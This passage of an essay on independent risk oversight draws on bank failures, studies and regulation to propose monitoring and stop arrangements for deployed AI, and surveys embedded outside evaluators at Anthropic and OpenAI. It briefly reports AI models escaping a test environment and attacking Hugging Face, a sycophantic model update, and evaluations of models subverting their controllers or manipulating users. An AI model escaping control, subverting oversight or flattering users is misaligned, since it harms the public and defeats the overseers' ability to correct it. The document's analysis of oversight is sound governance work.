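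A crisis could both drain a bank's capital and make an honest model fail. To separate the two, Begley and colleagues used a rule under which regulators penalise a bank once it has had five excess losses in a year. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank just past five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the line had almost five times as many excess losses in the following quarter as banks just under it. Some of them may have had worse models, but that would be a very large difference for banks only about one excess loss apart. In another area of bank regulation, Behn, Haselmann and Vig also found that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain.

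The averages also show that a model can look too cautious for years because large losses haven't happened yet. Between 2002 and 2006, banks in the study averaged 0.09 excess losses a quarter, a seventh of what accurate models should produce, so they could have argued that their models exaggerated risk. From 2007 to 2009, the average was 1.52. A year without an excess loss therefore didn't prove that JPMorgan's old model exaggerated risk.

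### Whether a separate checker helps

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large US banking groups on the strength of their risk departments. The score depended on whether a group had a chief risk officer, how senior and well paid that officer was, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured risk by how far a group's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Between 1995 and 2010, the shares of groups that scored one standard deviation higher fell 5% to 13% less on the worst days of the following year, depending on the method.

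A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would have done little to reduce the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli consider this hard to rule out, although further tests suggested it was not the whole explanation. They also found some support for the worry about quiet periods. Banks with strong risk departments had higher share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008 but not in ordinary years, so investors may have seen little value in these departments until it was too late. The groups with the worst falls in an earlier crisis, in 1998, did not afterwards strengthen their risk departments more than other groups did.

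A 2010 US law provided a cleaner test. It required banking groups with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 groups from 2005 to 2015, comparing those the law forced to change with those that already complied and with those just below the size limits. Neither the committee nor the officer reduced risk, and there was weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased it.

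Both studies can be right, because a bank can comply with the law by changing someone's job title, whereas the earlier study's score also reflected pay and seniority. That score may also have mostly identified banks that were already cautious. Either way, announcing a chief risk officer is weak evidence that an AI company has strong oversight.

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) provides the best evidence that a checker can help. At a major European bank, loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible, while risk managers received fixed salaries and took the blame for defaults. Officers could approve safer mortgages on their own, but a risk manager made the final decision on riskier ones. The bank separated the two groups by credit score and by the size of the loan relative to the home's value. In May 2009 it changed the threshold, so some mortgages that officers used to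 approve alone now also needed a risk manager's approval.

Berg studied 76,372 loan applications from 2008 to 2011. After the change, the odds of default fell by almost 60% for the newly reviewed group compared with the others. The effect also appeared at the new cutoff for review. Among loans worth 90% to 100% of the home's value, borrowers with a score of 5, whom officers approved alone, defaulted 4.36% of the time within two years. The rate was 2.54% for borrowers with the slightly worse score of 6, whom a risk manager also reviewed.

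These risk managers knew less than the officers. They all worked in one city, read the documents on a screen and did not talk to the applicants. They were no more useful when the officer was inexperienced, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the result. Berg compares them to the devil's advocate in the Catholic Church, who argues against making someone a saint and "doesn't know more" than the other side but has different incentives. This weakens the case for leaving oversight to whoever knows the system best.

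The bank's risk managers also had an implicit commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which discouraged them from rejecting too many. They accepted about 80%. By Berg's formula, about 10% of the loans they rejected would have defaulted within two years (the paper prints 15%, which does not follow from the formula). If the bank recovered about 70% of each bad loan, it would have lost roughly 1.5% a year on the rejected loans, slightly more than the 1% or so it earned. The rejections therefore probably saved a little money, although about nine in ten of the rejected applicants would not have defaulted in that time.

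Some officers seem to have changed the details they entered so that an application would avoid review. Berg could see their first entries, and correcting for the changes lowered the estimated effect on the default rate from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points. So officers could sometimes get around even a rule based on hard numbers, and Meta's questionnaire would probably be easier to get around, because a product team fills it in about its own project.

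Berg's study is better evidence for review before launch than for oversight afterwards, because the risk managers decided on loans before the bank paid them out and had no role after that. Withdrawing a live product also upsets many more people than refusing one applicant a mortgage.

### Who monitors deployed AI

Evidence about AI is much thinner, and some of the best figures come from hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of US hospitals, about half of which replied. Among those using AI to make predictions, such as which patients will deteriorate, 66% said a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named division or department leaders, and 41% named IT staff.

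That doesn't quite fit the drift claim, since committees came slightly ahead of the departments. But hospitals are a weak test of the claim, because most of them use AI from the company that supplies their patient records and don't earn money by selling it, although some use it to simplify billing. Hospitals could also name several accountable bodies; 74% did, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues see a parallel with the three lines model, but having four accountable bodies could also mean that each leaves the work to the others. Only 58% of the hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them, and 18% didn't know whether they did so at all.

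For the companies building the most advanced models, the main source of information is their published policies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that about half of the policies it reviewed describe a dedicated system for responding to incidents, including internal teams that review alerts and investigate. A company can publish such a policy without saying whom the team reports to or whether the team can withdraw a model.

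It is also unclear how well monitoring works, whoever does it. Of the 94 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 presented a method or tool. Forty-five of these included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine reported tests in a live system. The evidence on generative AI came mostly from non-academic sources and vendors' claims. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical systems, also found limited direct evidence on live monitoring.

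These figures show who is responsible at one moment, so they can't show whether responsibility moves. The hospital survey first included its question about accountability in 2024, so it has no trend data. For AI companies, the claim that oversight drifts towards the business after launch still rests on individual cases.

### The trouble with studying failures

Official inquiries usually follow disasters. Suppose 90% of banks have risk staff who defer to the business, and this has no effect on whether a bank gets into trouble. Investigators will still find deferential risk staff at about nine in ten troubled banks, and will blame them each time. Finding out whether deference matters requires comparing troubled banks with banks where nothing went wrong.

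Archegos allows a partial comparison, because several banks were exposed to the same client's collapse. Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported no significant losses, so heavy losses were not inevitable. But Credit Suisse's directors investigated only their own bank, and their report doesn't show whether the others had stronger risk officers, held smaller positions or sold faster. Better margin terms may not have been enough. If Credit Suisse was the only bank still using static margin on the swaps alone, as Archegos told the bank, then Nomura had stricter terms and still lost heavily.

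Wells Fargo appears on both sides of the comparison. It may have escaped the loss because of the reforms after its sales scandal, which moved thousands of risk staff out of the business units, but one bank avoiding one loss does not prove that.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators who know the outcome can pick out the warnings that came true. The $6.3 billion estimate that JPMorgan's trading unit dismissed now looks prophetic. Credit Suisse's model gave an alarming figure for Archegos in August 2020 and a tiny one three weeks before the default. If Archegos had survived, someone could have cited the second figure as evidence that the first was a false alarm. If users had been happy with OpenAI's update, few people would remember that some testers had found the model slightly off.

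Some of the evidence is stronger than the rest. A limit records what a bank considered too risky before it knew the outcome, so ignoring one is more telling than ignoring a colleague's unease. The Credit Suisse analyst who wrote in September 2020 that a salesman was running the business's risk unit did not know what would happen the following March. The studies of loans and trading losses are also stronger evidence, because they include loans that borrowers repaid and quarters in which nothing happened. They support two of the causes fairly well: people hold back bad news that reflects on them, and a reviewer with different incentives can improve decisions. They provide much less evidence about launch budgets or repeated exceptions, for which we rely mostly on the cases.

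### Where AI companies differ

An AI company can often stop more cheaply than a bank. JPMorgan's traders would have had to sell part of a $157 billion portfolio while other traders knew they were selling, whereas OpenAI restored the previous version of its model in about 24 hours. In the invented example, the unit kept the system running because stopping would cost it $2 million a week and the risk cost it only $0.5 million. If switching to an older, safer version cost it just $0.3 million a week, the unit would switch, even while bearing only 5% of the harm. A company might find it easier to provide such a version than to raise the unit's share to 20%.

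But AI companies have fewer ways to find out how good their checkers are. Berg had tens of thousands of similar mortgages, each of which defaulted or didn't within two years. Hertzberg and his colleagues could compare one bank's ratings with those of its competitors. A company that releases a few major models a year, each different from the last, has no comparable evidence and may not learn for a long time whether a delay was worthwhile. It could judge its checkers better on small updates, which are much more numerous.

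The data may also be outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information for monitoring after deployment: how customers build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what harm results. Unlike a bank, which can see its own traders' positions, a developer that sells access to its model may see the requests that arrive but little of what happens next, because another company operates the application. The developer's product team then also knows less than the operator, and moving oversight to a separate department inside the developer would not fix this.

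Finally, the invented company had to pay for all the harm it caused, and an AI company might not. Suppose it would pay only 10% of the $500 million, with the public bearing the rest. The company's expected cost would fall to $1 million a week, so the company as a whole would now keep the system running for $2 million, even though the total expected harm is still $10 million. A risk officer with no stake in the product and full power to stop it would still let it run if they were protecting the company's finances.

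## Rules and company arrangements that protect an independent check

All four banks had risk departments and internal auditors, so it is fair to ask whether the three lines model works at all. The harshest official verdict is in *Changing banking for good* (2013), by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. Britain's parliament appointed the commission in 2012, after traders had manipulated Libor, a benchmark interest rate. The commission concluded that the model seemed to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" at the many banks that used it.

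### Bad design or bad execution

The commission thought banks had blurred responsibility for risk. When several departments watch the same risk, the business may leave it to compliance, while compliance assumes the business is still watching. Compliance staff who help design a product find that product harder to judge later. The commission also complained that the people checking the business, which earned the money, had too little standing to challenge it effectively. In much of the system, people followed procedures without exercising judgment.

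The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's body in Britain, welcomed the report and read it as a criticism of banks that had blurred the lines rather than of the model itself. Auditors have an obvious interest in that reading, but it fits the commission's recommendations, which were to keep the three lines, separate them more clearly and give the checkers more authority. Schuett also acknowledges the model's critics, but quotes two defenders who called it "the most carefully articulated risk management system" so far.

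Three of the bank cases fit this reply. Risk staff at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo answered in practice to the business, and risk staff at Commonwealth Bank were doing the business's work. Credit Suisse is harder to explain this way, because its central credit team sat outside the business and could veto a risk, and one of its analysts saw the danger six months before the loss. The team probably still lacked status, as a defender could answer, but that answer could excuse almost any failure, because a defender can give it whenever risk staff lose an argument. If the model works only when risk staff have unusual standing, a company also needs a way to give them that standing, which the model doesn't provide.

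The complaints also continued after a decade of reform. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), a review by a standards body for financial markets, reports that the model has contributed to problems including disputed accountabilities, duplicated work and knowledge confined to separate departments.

In Berg's study of a mortgage lender, review by a risk manager did reduce defaults. The biggest difference from Credit Suisse seems to be what happened when nobody acted. The lender made no loan if the risk manager did nothing, whereas Credit Suisse's trades continued unless somebody stopped them, so any delay favoured the business. A live AI system also keeps running unless somebody stops it, so the most promising arrangements change what happens when nobody acts.

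### Protecting the head of risk

The commission wanted banks to get the agreement of their non-executive directors, who sit on the board but don't run the company, before dismissing or punishing the chief risk officer. One named director would be personally responsible for protecting that officer's independence. The heads of compliance and internal audit would get similar protection. An officer who blocked a profitable product could then keep the job even if the head of that product complained to the chief executive. Claudia Russ Anderson had no such protection at Wells Fargo, where she reported to the executive whose sales targets she was supposed to challenge.

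Protecting checkers' pay and performance reviews matters as much as protecting them from dismissal. The commission approved of banks that let risk and compliance staff help assess the business's employees, but warned that letting those employees assess the checkers could undermine their independence. Technology companies could easily overlook this risk because many use colleagues' reviews to decide promotions, so a safety researcher may need praise from engineers whose launch they delayed.

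A company can satisfy all these rules and still weaken the officer by cutting their staff or no longer inviting them to meetings. It can also appoint someone agreeable, as JPMorgan arguably did when it chose Irvin Goldman on the advice of the executive he would be checking. Meta's settlement with the Federal Trade Commission protected the chief privacy officer's job, but not the privacy teams' power to delay a launch. To protect an independent check, a company should therefore also require its board to approve any reduction in the officer's powers.

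The commission also tried to change the business's incentives by proposing to defer much more of senior bankers' bonuses, in some cases for up to ten years, so that a bank could cancel them if harm emerged later. Deferral makes a manager bear more of the cost of a bad decision, although a manager who owns millions of dollars in shares may care little about a bonus.

### Approving changes after launch

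Commonwealth Bank required second-line sign-off for new products but not for most later changes. An AI company should require this sign-off for material changes as well as launches. It could define material changes in advance as those that replace the underlying model, let the system take a new kind of action, open it to a new group of users or remove a safeguard.

The product team will still have to classify many changes itself, and it can make honest mistakes. Random checks can catch some of them. Suppose a team makes 200 changes a month and sends the ten it considers material to the risk team, which also picks 20 of the other 190 at random. If five of those 190 are really material, the risk team has a 43% chance of finding at least one of them that month. If the mistakes continue at the same rate, the chance rises to 81% over three months.

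A team can also divide one large change into a dozen small ones, each too minor to need approval. This can happen without any intent to avoid review. Several changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial to OpenAI's staff, but together they appear to have made the model sycophantic. Every few months, the risk team should compare the live system with the last version it approved, even if every change since then was small.

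### Measures that the product team cannot change

Someone outside the product team should choose the measures and the thresholds, because a team that chooses its own can end a breach by changing the measure, as JPMorgan's traders did when they adopted a new risk model. The product team can still propose a better measure. The risk team then runs the old and new measures side by side for a few months and adjusts the limit to fit the new one.

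JPMorgan did not lower the unit's risk limit to match its new model, which halved the unit's value at risk to $66 million. Under the new model, a limit of $47.5 million would have been as strict as the old limit of $95 million, and the unit would still have been in breach.

A risk team that controls its own measures can do little with them unless it also controls the data. Credit Suisse's central credit team set its own limits but had to ask the business's risk unit to run any stress test designed for a particular client. An AI risk team needs its own access to the logs and the means to run its own tests. It also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise when the product team is right, because a risk team that defends a bad measure for years will eventually lose everyone's respect.

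### Limits, exceptions and deadlines

Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers set thresholds for unacceptable risk. They cite a US government framework under which a developer should safely halt deployment if, for example, severe harm is already occurring. In the strictest version, crossing a threshold automatically triggers a pause unless someone senior signs an exception.

JPMorgan already had nearly this rule in writing, but executives came to treat a breach as a prompt for discussion. An AI company can make the rule harder to ignore by having software restore a model's previous version when the current one passes the limit. A bank can't automatically restore an earlier portfolio, because it needs buyers for what it sells.

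The weakness is that signing an exception can take seconds. Jamie Dimon approved a higher limit for the whole bank with a two-word email. The form should at least state what compliance would cost and include the risk team's own opinion. Raising a limit or changing a measure during a breach should require the same procedure. Otherwise a manager who can't get an exception will ask for a higher limit, as Credit Suisse's staff did for Archegos.

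Exceptions also need deadlines. Credit Suisse's oversight committee decided to return to Archegos at "a future meeting" and did so more than five months later. A stricter rule could limit an exception to a week, let an executive renew it once, and let only the board renew it again. Credit Suisse's breaches from clients' trading had been open for 47 days on average, so a typical one would have reached the board after 14 days. With about a thousand breaches open, the board would have had far too many to read, so management would have had to reduce the risks or admit that many limits were too tight, either of which would have been an improvement.

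A team can also get around a deadline by complying for a day and then breaching the limit again, which may restart the count. The company should therefore count the total days in breach over each quarter.

### Budgets, rotation and audit

A protected monitoring budget would come from the board or the chief executive and last as long as the system runs, so the head of the product could not cut it in a bad quarter. It would address the problem at Credit Suisse, where the business never funded a cheap software fix for Archegos's shrinking margin.

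The risk team's budget can become inadequate as the number of users grows, even if nobody cuts it. A random sample of 1,000 conversations a day measures a common fault about equally well whether the system handles 100,000 conversations a day or 2 million. But a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would happen 20 times a day among 2 million, and the sample would have only a 1% chance of including one of them. The team would need more money to search for rare faults, especially in the conversations where they would do the most harm.

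Hertzberg and colleagues found that loan officers became more candid when a successor was about to read their files. An AI company could similarly move reviewers to a different product every two or three years, with a month of overlap so that the successor can learn the system. The company would still lose some expertise with each move. Fixing the dates in advance prevents a manager from using rotation to get rid of a demanding reviewer.

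Internal audit can check whether these arrangements work in practice. Auditors might pick 20 expired exceptions and see whether the product team complied when each one ended. Reading the policy is much easier but much less useful, and Wells Fargo's auditors mostly did that when they reviewed the branch network's bonuses. Auditors should also decide when a problem is fixed, since Commonwealth Bank's staff closed four money-laundering problems without fully fixing them. But audits happen only occasionally, so they can't replace someone with the power to stop the system at any time.

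### What bank rules require

Some of these arrangements are already compulsory for large banks. Guidelines that the OCC adopted in 2014, originally for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, define a "front line unit" as one that is accountable for a risk and that earns revenue or reduces costs, supports the delivery of products to customers, or provides technology services. If the definition applied to AI companies, a research division that builds models could count as front line even though it sells nothing to customers.

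Under the same guidelines, no front line executive may oversee the independent risk department, and the board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, pay and removal of the department's head. A bank may still keep other risk staff inside the business, as Wells Fargo did, but those staff can't replace the independent ones.

The rules on models are weaker. In 2011, American regulators issued guidance, SR 11-7, that advised banks to review each model at least once a year. The regulators also noted that reviewers have stronger incentives to challenge a model when they are separate from its developers. The guidance had been in place for almost ten months when JPMorgan approved its new value-at-risk model, so it evidently did not guarantee a good review.

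On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts with enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get changes made. This is close to a definition of an independent check. But the guidance says the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure, and it lets each bank decide how often to conduct reviews.

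This has some merit, because a separate department that doesn't understand a model will produce the box-ticking that the parliamentary commission complained about. But a bank can more easily show a regulator its organisation chart than the rigour of its reviews. The guidance also allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before finishing the review, provided it considers controls such as restricting or closely monitoring the model. JPMorgan's traders could have argued in January 2012 that they had such a need, because they were over their limit.

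Banks do not have to follow the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that ignoring it will not in itself lead to criticism from supervisors, and that it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's older credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that talks to the same borrower, although regulators still expect the bank to decide on suitable controls for the chatbot. The agencies plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

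### Making a named person answerable

Britain and Australia also hold individual executives accountable. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers avoided blame by claiming that everyone had taken part in a decision, and called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence". The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the commission's principle that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

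Since March 2016, British banks have had to assign each important responsibility to a named senior manager, whom regulators can fine or ban. The rules also make particular directors responsible for protecting the independence of risk, compliance and internal audit. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent a failure. Parliament put that requirement into law in 2013 but removed it in 2016, so regulators now have to prove that a manager didn't take such steps.

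Australia introduced similar rules for its largest banks in July 2018, two months after the Commonwealth Bank inquiry reported. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced them in March 2024. Senior executives must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law, and companies generally have to defer at least 40% of these executives' bonuses for four years.

A rule like this would have helped Commonwealth Bank's executives, who struggled to work out whom to penalise for the missing reports. It might also have forced OpenAI to record who decided to launch the sycophantic update. But naming an owner does not create an independent check, because the owner could easily be the head of the product. The British rules go further and make named people responsible for protecting the checkers.

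### What the European Union requires of AI companies

The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Under Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the company that provides such a system must have a plan for monitoring it throughout its life, collect and analyse data on its performance, and check that it still meets the act's requirements. The article doesn't specify who inside the company should do this, so the product team can do all of it.

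The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The duty to suspend use and the requirement that overseers have authority are valuable, but the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff. A recruitment manager whose department saves money by using a system could therefore be the person who decides whether there is reason to think it presents a risk.

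Most of these rules do not apply yet, because the European Union amended the act in July 2026 and postponed Article 26, along with the main requirements for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed and formally applied from August 2, 2026. It has little practical effect yet, because the EU postponed the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that providers are supposed to check their systems against. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with an optional template for companies.

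Systems already on the market before the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to describe a change as minor, and the product team will usually be the first to describe it. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.)

The rules for the most capable general-purpose models are already in force. Companies can follow them by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which OpenAI and Google have signed and Meta has refused to sign. Unlike the two articles, the code asks for some independence. It expects each company to make one senior executive responsible for supporting and monitoring how it manages the gravest risks, and that executive should not also run research or product development. Mia Glaese leads both research and safety at OpenAI, so she would be a poor fit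 for the role, though OpenAI may have given it to someone else.

The code also sets deadlines for telling regulators about serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or property. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. These deadlines are useful because no manager can extend them to protect a launch. But they run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A product team that rarely looks for harm will trigger few of them, so the deadlines work best where someone with no stake in the product is also looking.

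The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, and the company not retaliating against workers who give authorities information about those risks. A survey might reach an employee like the Credit Suisse analyst who confided to his supervisor that he no longer trusted the business's risk unit.

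| Rule | Whom it covers | Does it demand monitoring? | Does it demand independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC guidelines, 2014 | Large US banks | Yes | Yes. Front line executives may not oversee the independent risk department. |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly US banks with over $30 billion in assets, excluding their generative AI and AI agents | Recommends it | Recommends enough for reviewers to be objective |
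| British senior managers regime | Banks and other financial firms | Makes named people answerable for controls | Yes, by naming directors to protect the checkers |
| Australian accountability regime | Banks, insurers and pension funds | Makes named people answerable for controls | Not by itself |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk AI | Yes, with a duty to suspend | No |
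| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of the most capable models that sign it | Yes | Partly. The executive who monitors risk should not run research or products. |

### A plan for one assistant

Suppose a travel company has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions, changes bookings and pays refunds. It handles 200,000 conversations a day and makes a serious mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight, in one of every 1,000. The assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, so neither Article 26 nor Article 72 would require the following plan.

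Suppose a central risk team grades a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the previous day, and more than three serious mistakes counts as a breach. The team reports to a head of risk whom only the board can remove. An update then raises the true rate of serious mistakes to five in every 1,000 conversations.

| Number of mistakes that triggers a pause | False alarms with a sound version | Chance of catching the faulty update in one day's sample | Average number of daily samples needed |
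|---|---|---|---|
| Four | About seven a year | 74% | 1.4 |
| Six | About one every five years | 38% | 2.6 |

The product team could reasonably complain about seven false alarms a year and propose a trigger of six. This seemingly small technical change would mean waiting an extra 1.2 days on average. Because the faulty version makes 800 more serious mistakes a day than a sound one, the delay would allow about 1,000 more. Someone outside the product team should decide whether having fewer false alarms justifies those mistakes. The company can also make false alarms less disruptive by keeping the previous version ready, as OpenAI did.

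| When | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| By 9 a.m. every day | The central risk team | It finishes grading the sample and reports any breach. |
| Within one hour of a breach | The risk team's duty officer or the product team's on-call engineer | Either one restores the previous version without asking permission. |
| Within 24 hours | The risk team | It grades another 2,000 conversations with the withdrawn version, which may return if they contain no more than five serious mistakes. |
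| At any time after the withdrawal | The chief executive | They may sign an exception that brings the version back for up to 72 hours. The head of risk adds a written opinion, and the board's risk committee receives both that day. |
| When the 72 hours end | The board's risk committee | Software withdraws the version again unless the committee renews the exception, which it may do once, for up to seven days. |
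| Every three months | Internal auditors | They check whether staff met these deadlines and report to the board. |

A sound version would pass the second test about 98% of the time, so most false alarms would keep the company on an older version for no more than a day. A faulty version would pass about 7% of the time, and the daily samples could still reveal the fault. If the previous version has the same fault, the duty officer can turn off refunds and booking changes and send those customers to human staff.

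The duty officer may also order a pause of up to 24 hours because something seems wrong, even if every metric looks fine. OpenAI's testers were uneasy despite good test results but had no other evidence, and under this rule their unease could have justified a pause. To discourage needless pauses, the risk committee would review each one and consider the pattern when it sets the head of risk's pay. The committee should also consider missed faults, or the risk team will learn that doing nothing is safer.

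At three minutes per conversation, grading the daily sample alone would take 50 hours of work. Software could do much of it, as long as the risk team controls the software and people regularly check its grades. The board would set the grading budget for as long as the assistant runs, and the reviewers would change every two years on dates fixed in advance.

The plan would be much less effective against a harm that graders can't see in a single conversation, such as customers slowly losing the habit of checking what the assistant has booked. The chief executive and the risk committee could also jointly keep a faulty version running for ten days, adding about 8,000 serious mistakes to the number a sound version would make. They would have to do so in writing, with the head of risk's objection attached.

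## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff from outside organisations work on their premises, with access to models and records that outsiders rarely see. Unlike a duty officer who can switch off an AI assistant, these people, usually called embedded evaluators, do not work for the company that sells it. They can look for problems and publish much of what they find, but neither company announced that the evaluators could pause, restrict or withdraw a model.

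The idea gained support after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

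### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and that the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. METR's team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

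According to Sizov (2026), who covered the announcement for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

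These terms are better than METR's earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR's next report shows how much redaction can matter. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, work equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

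METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. This right to redact was much broader than the categories announced in October. The project began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference, so the next report will be a better test of the new terms.

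In November, a committee of Britain's House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the full report, saying the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Publishing a way to speed up AI research could be dangerous, which is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a legislature or regulator could examine it in confidence.

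METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold the company had set itself for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR, an outsider that had seen internal data, could publicly question the company's reading of its own threshold.

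Some critics think the arrangement is mostly for show. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is socially too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published the terms, which partly answer the complaint about publishing but not the one about authority.

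### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. It divided the work among four organisations, each with its own agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the scopes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research has the broadest placement. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether models try to subvert the people who are supposed to control them. They will look at whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it.

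METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is planned.

In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, so its staff are not quite embedded evaluators in the usual sense.

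Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see it as an independent check. The work could still make the models safer.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
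|---|---|---|
| Access | Laptops, offices and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Agreed topics in alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses free computing credits from them | METR and Transluce take no payment. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. |
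| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Redaction | Narrow categories under the October terms | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, though Apollo says an unfavourable finding is not enough |
| Who can end it | The arrangement is voluntary, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority | Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. Anything further needs OpenAI's agreement. |
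| Systems in use | Partly, through incidents and internal practices | Mostly models in training or internal use. Transluce will publish on released models. |
| Stop authority | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's programme covers the public product only marginally. Transluce's work comes closest to addressing the failure behind the sycophantic ChatGPT update, because it examines whether the company's tests would detect a model manipulating people. But six weeks is too short to reveal slower harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

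Starting with internal use makes sense because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also recommends starting there, but it calls for continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months and a clear route for escalation. The pilots at OpenAI are too short to count as continuous.

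### Conversations that need permission

Most of what is known about the four bank failures comes from emails, recorded calls and interviews. An evaluator who read only Credit Suisse's formal reports on Archegos would have seen limit breaches and a plan to deal with them, but not the credit analyst's private message complaining about the business's risk unit.

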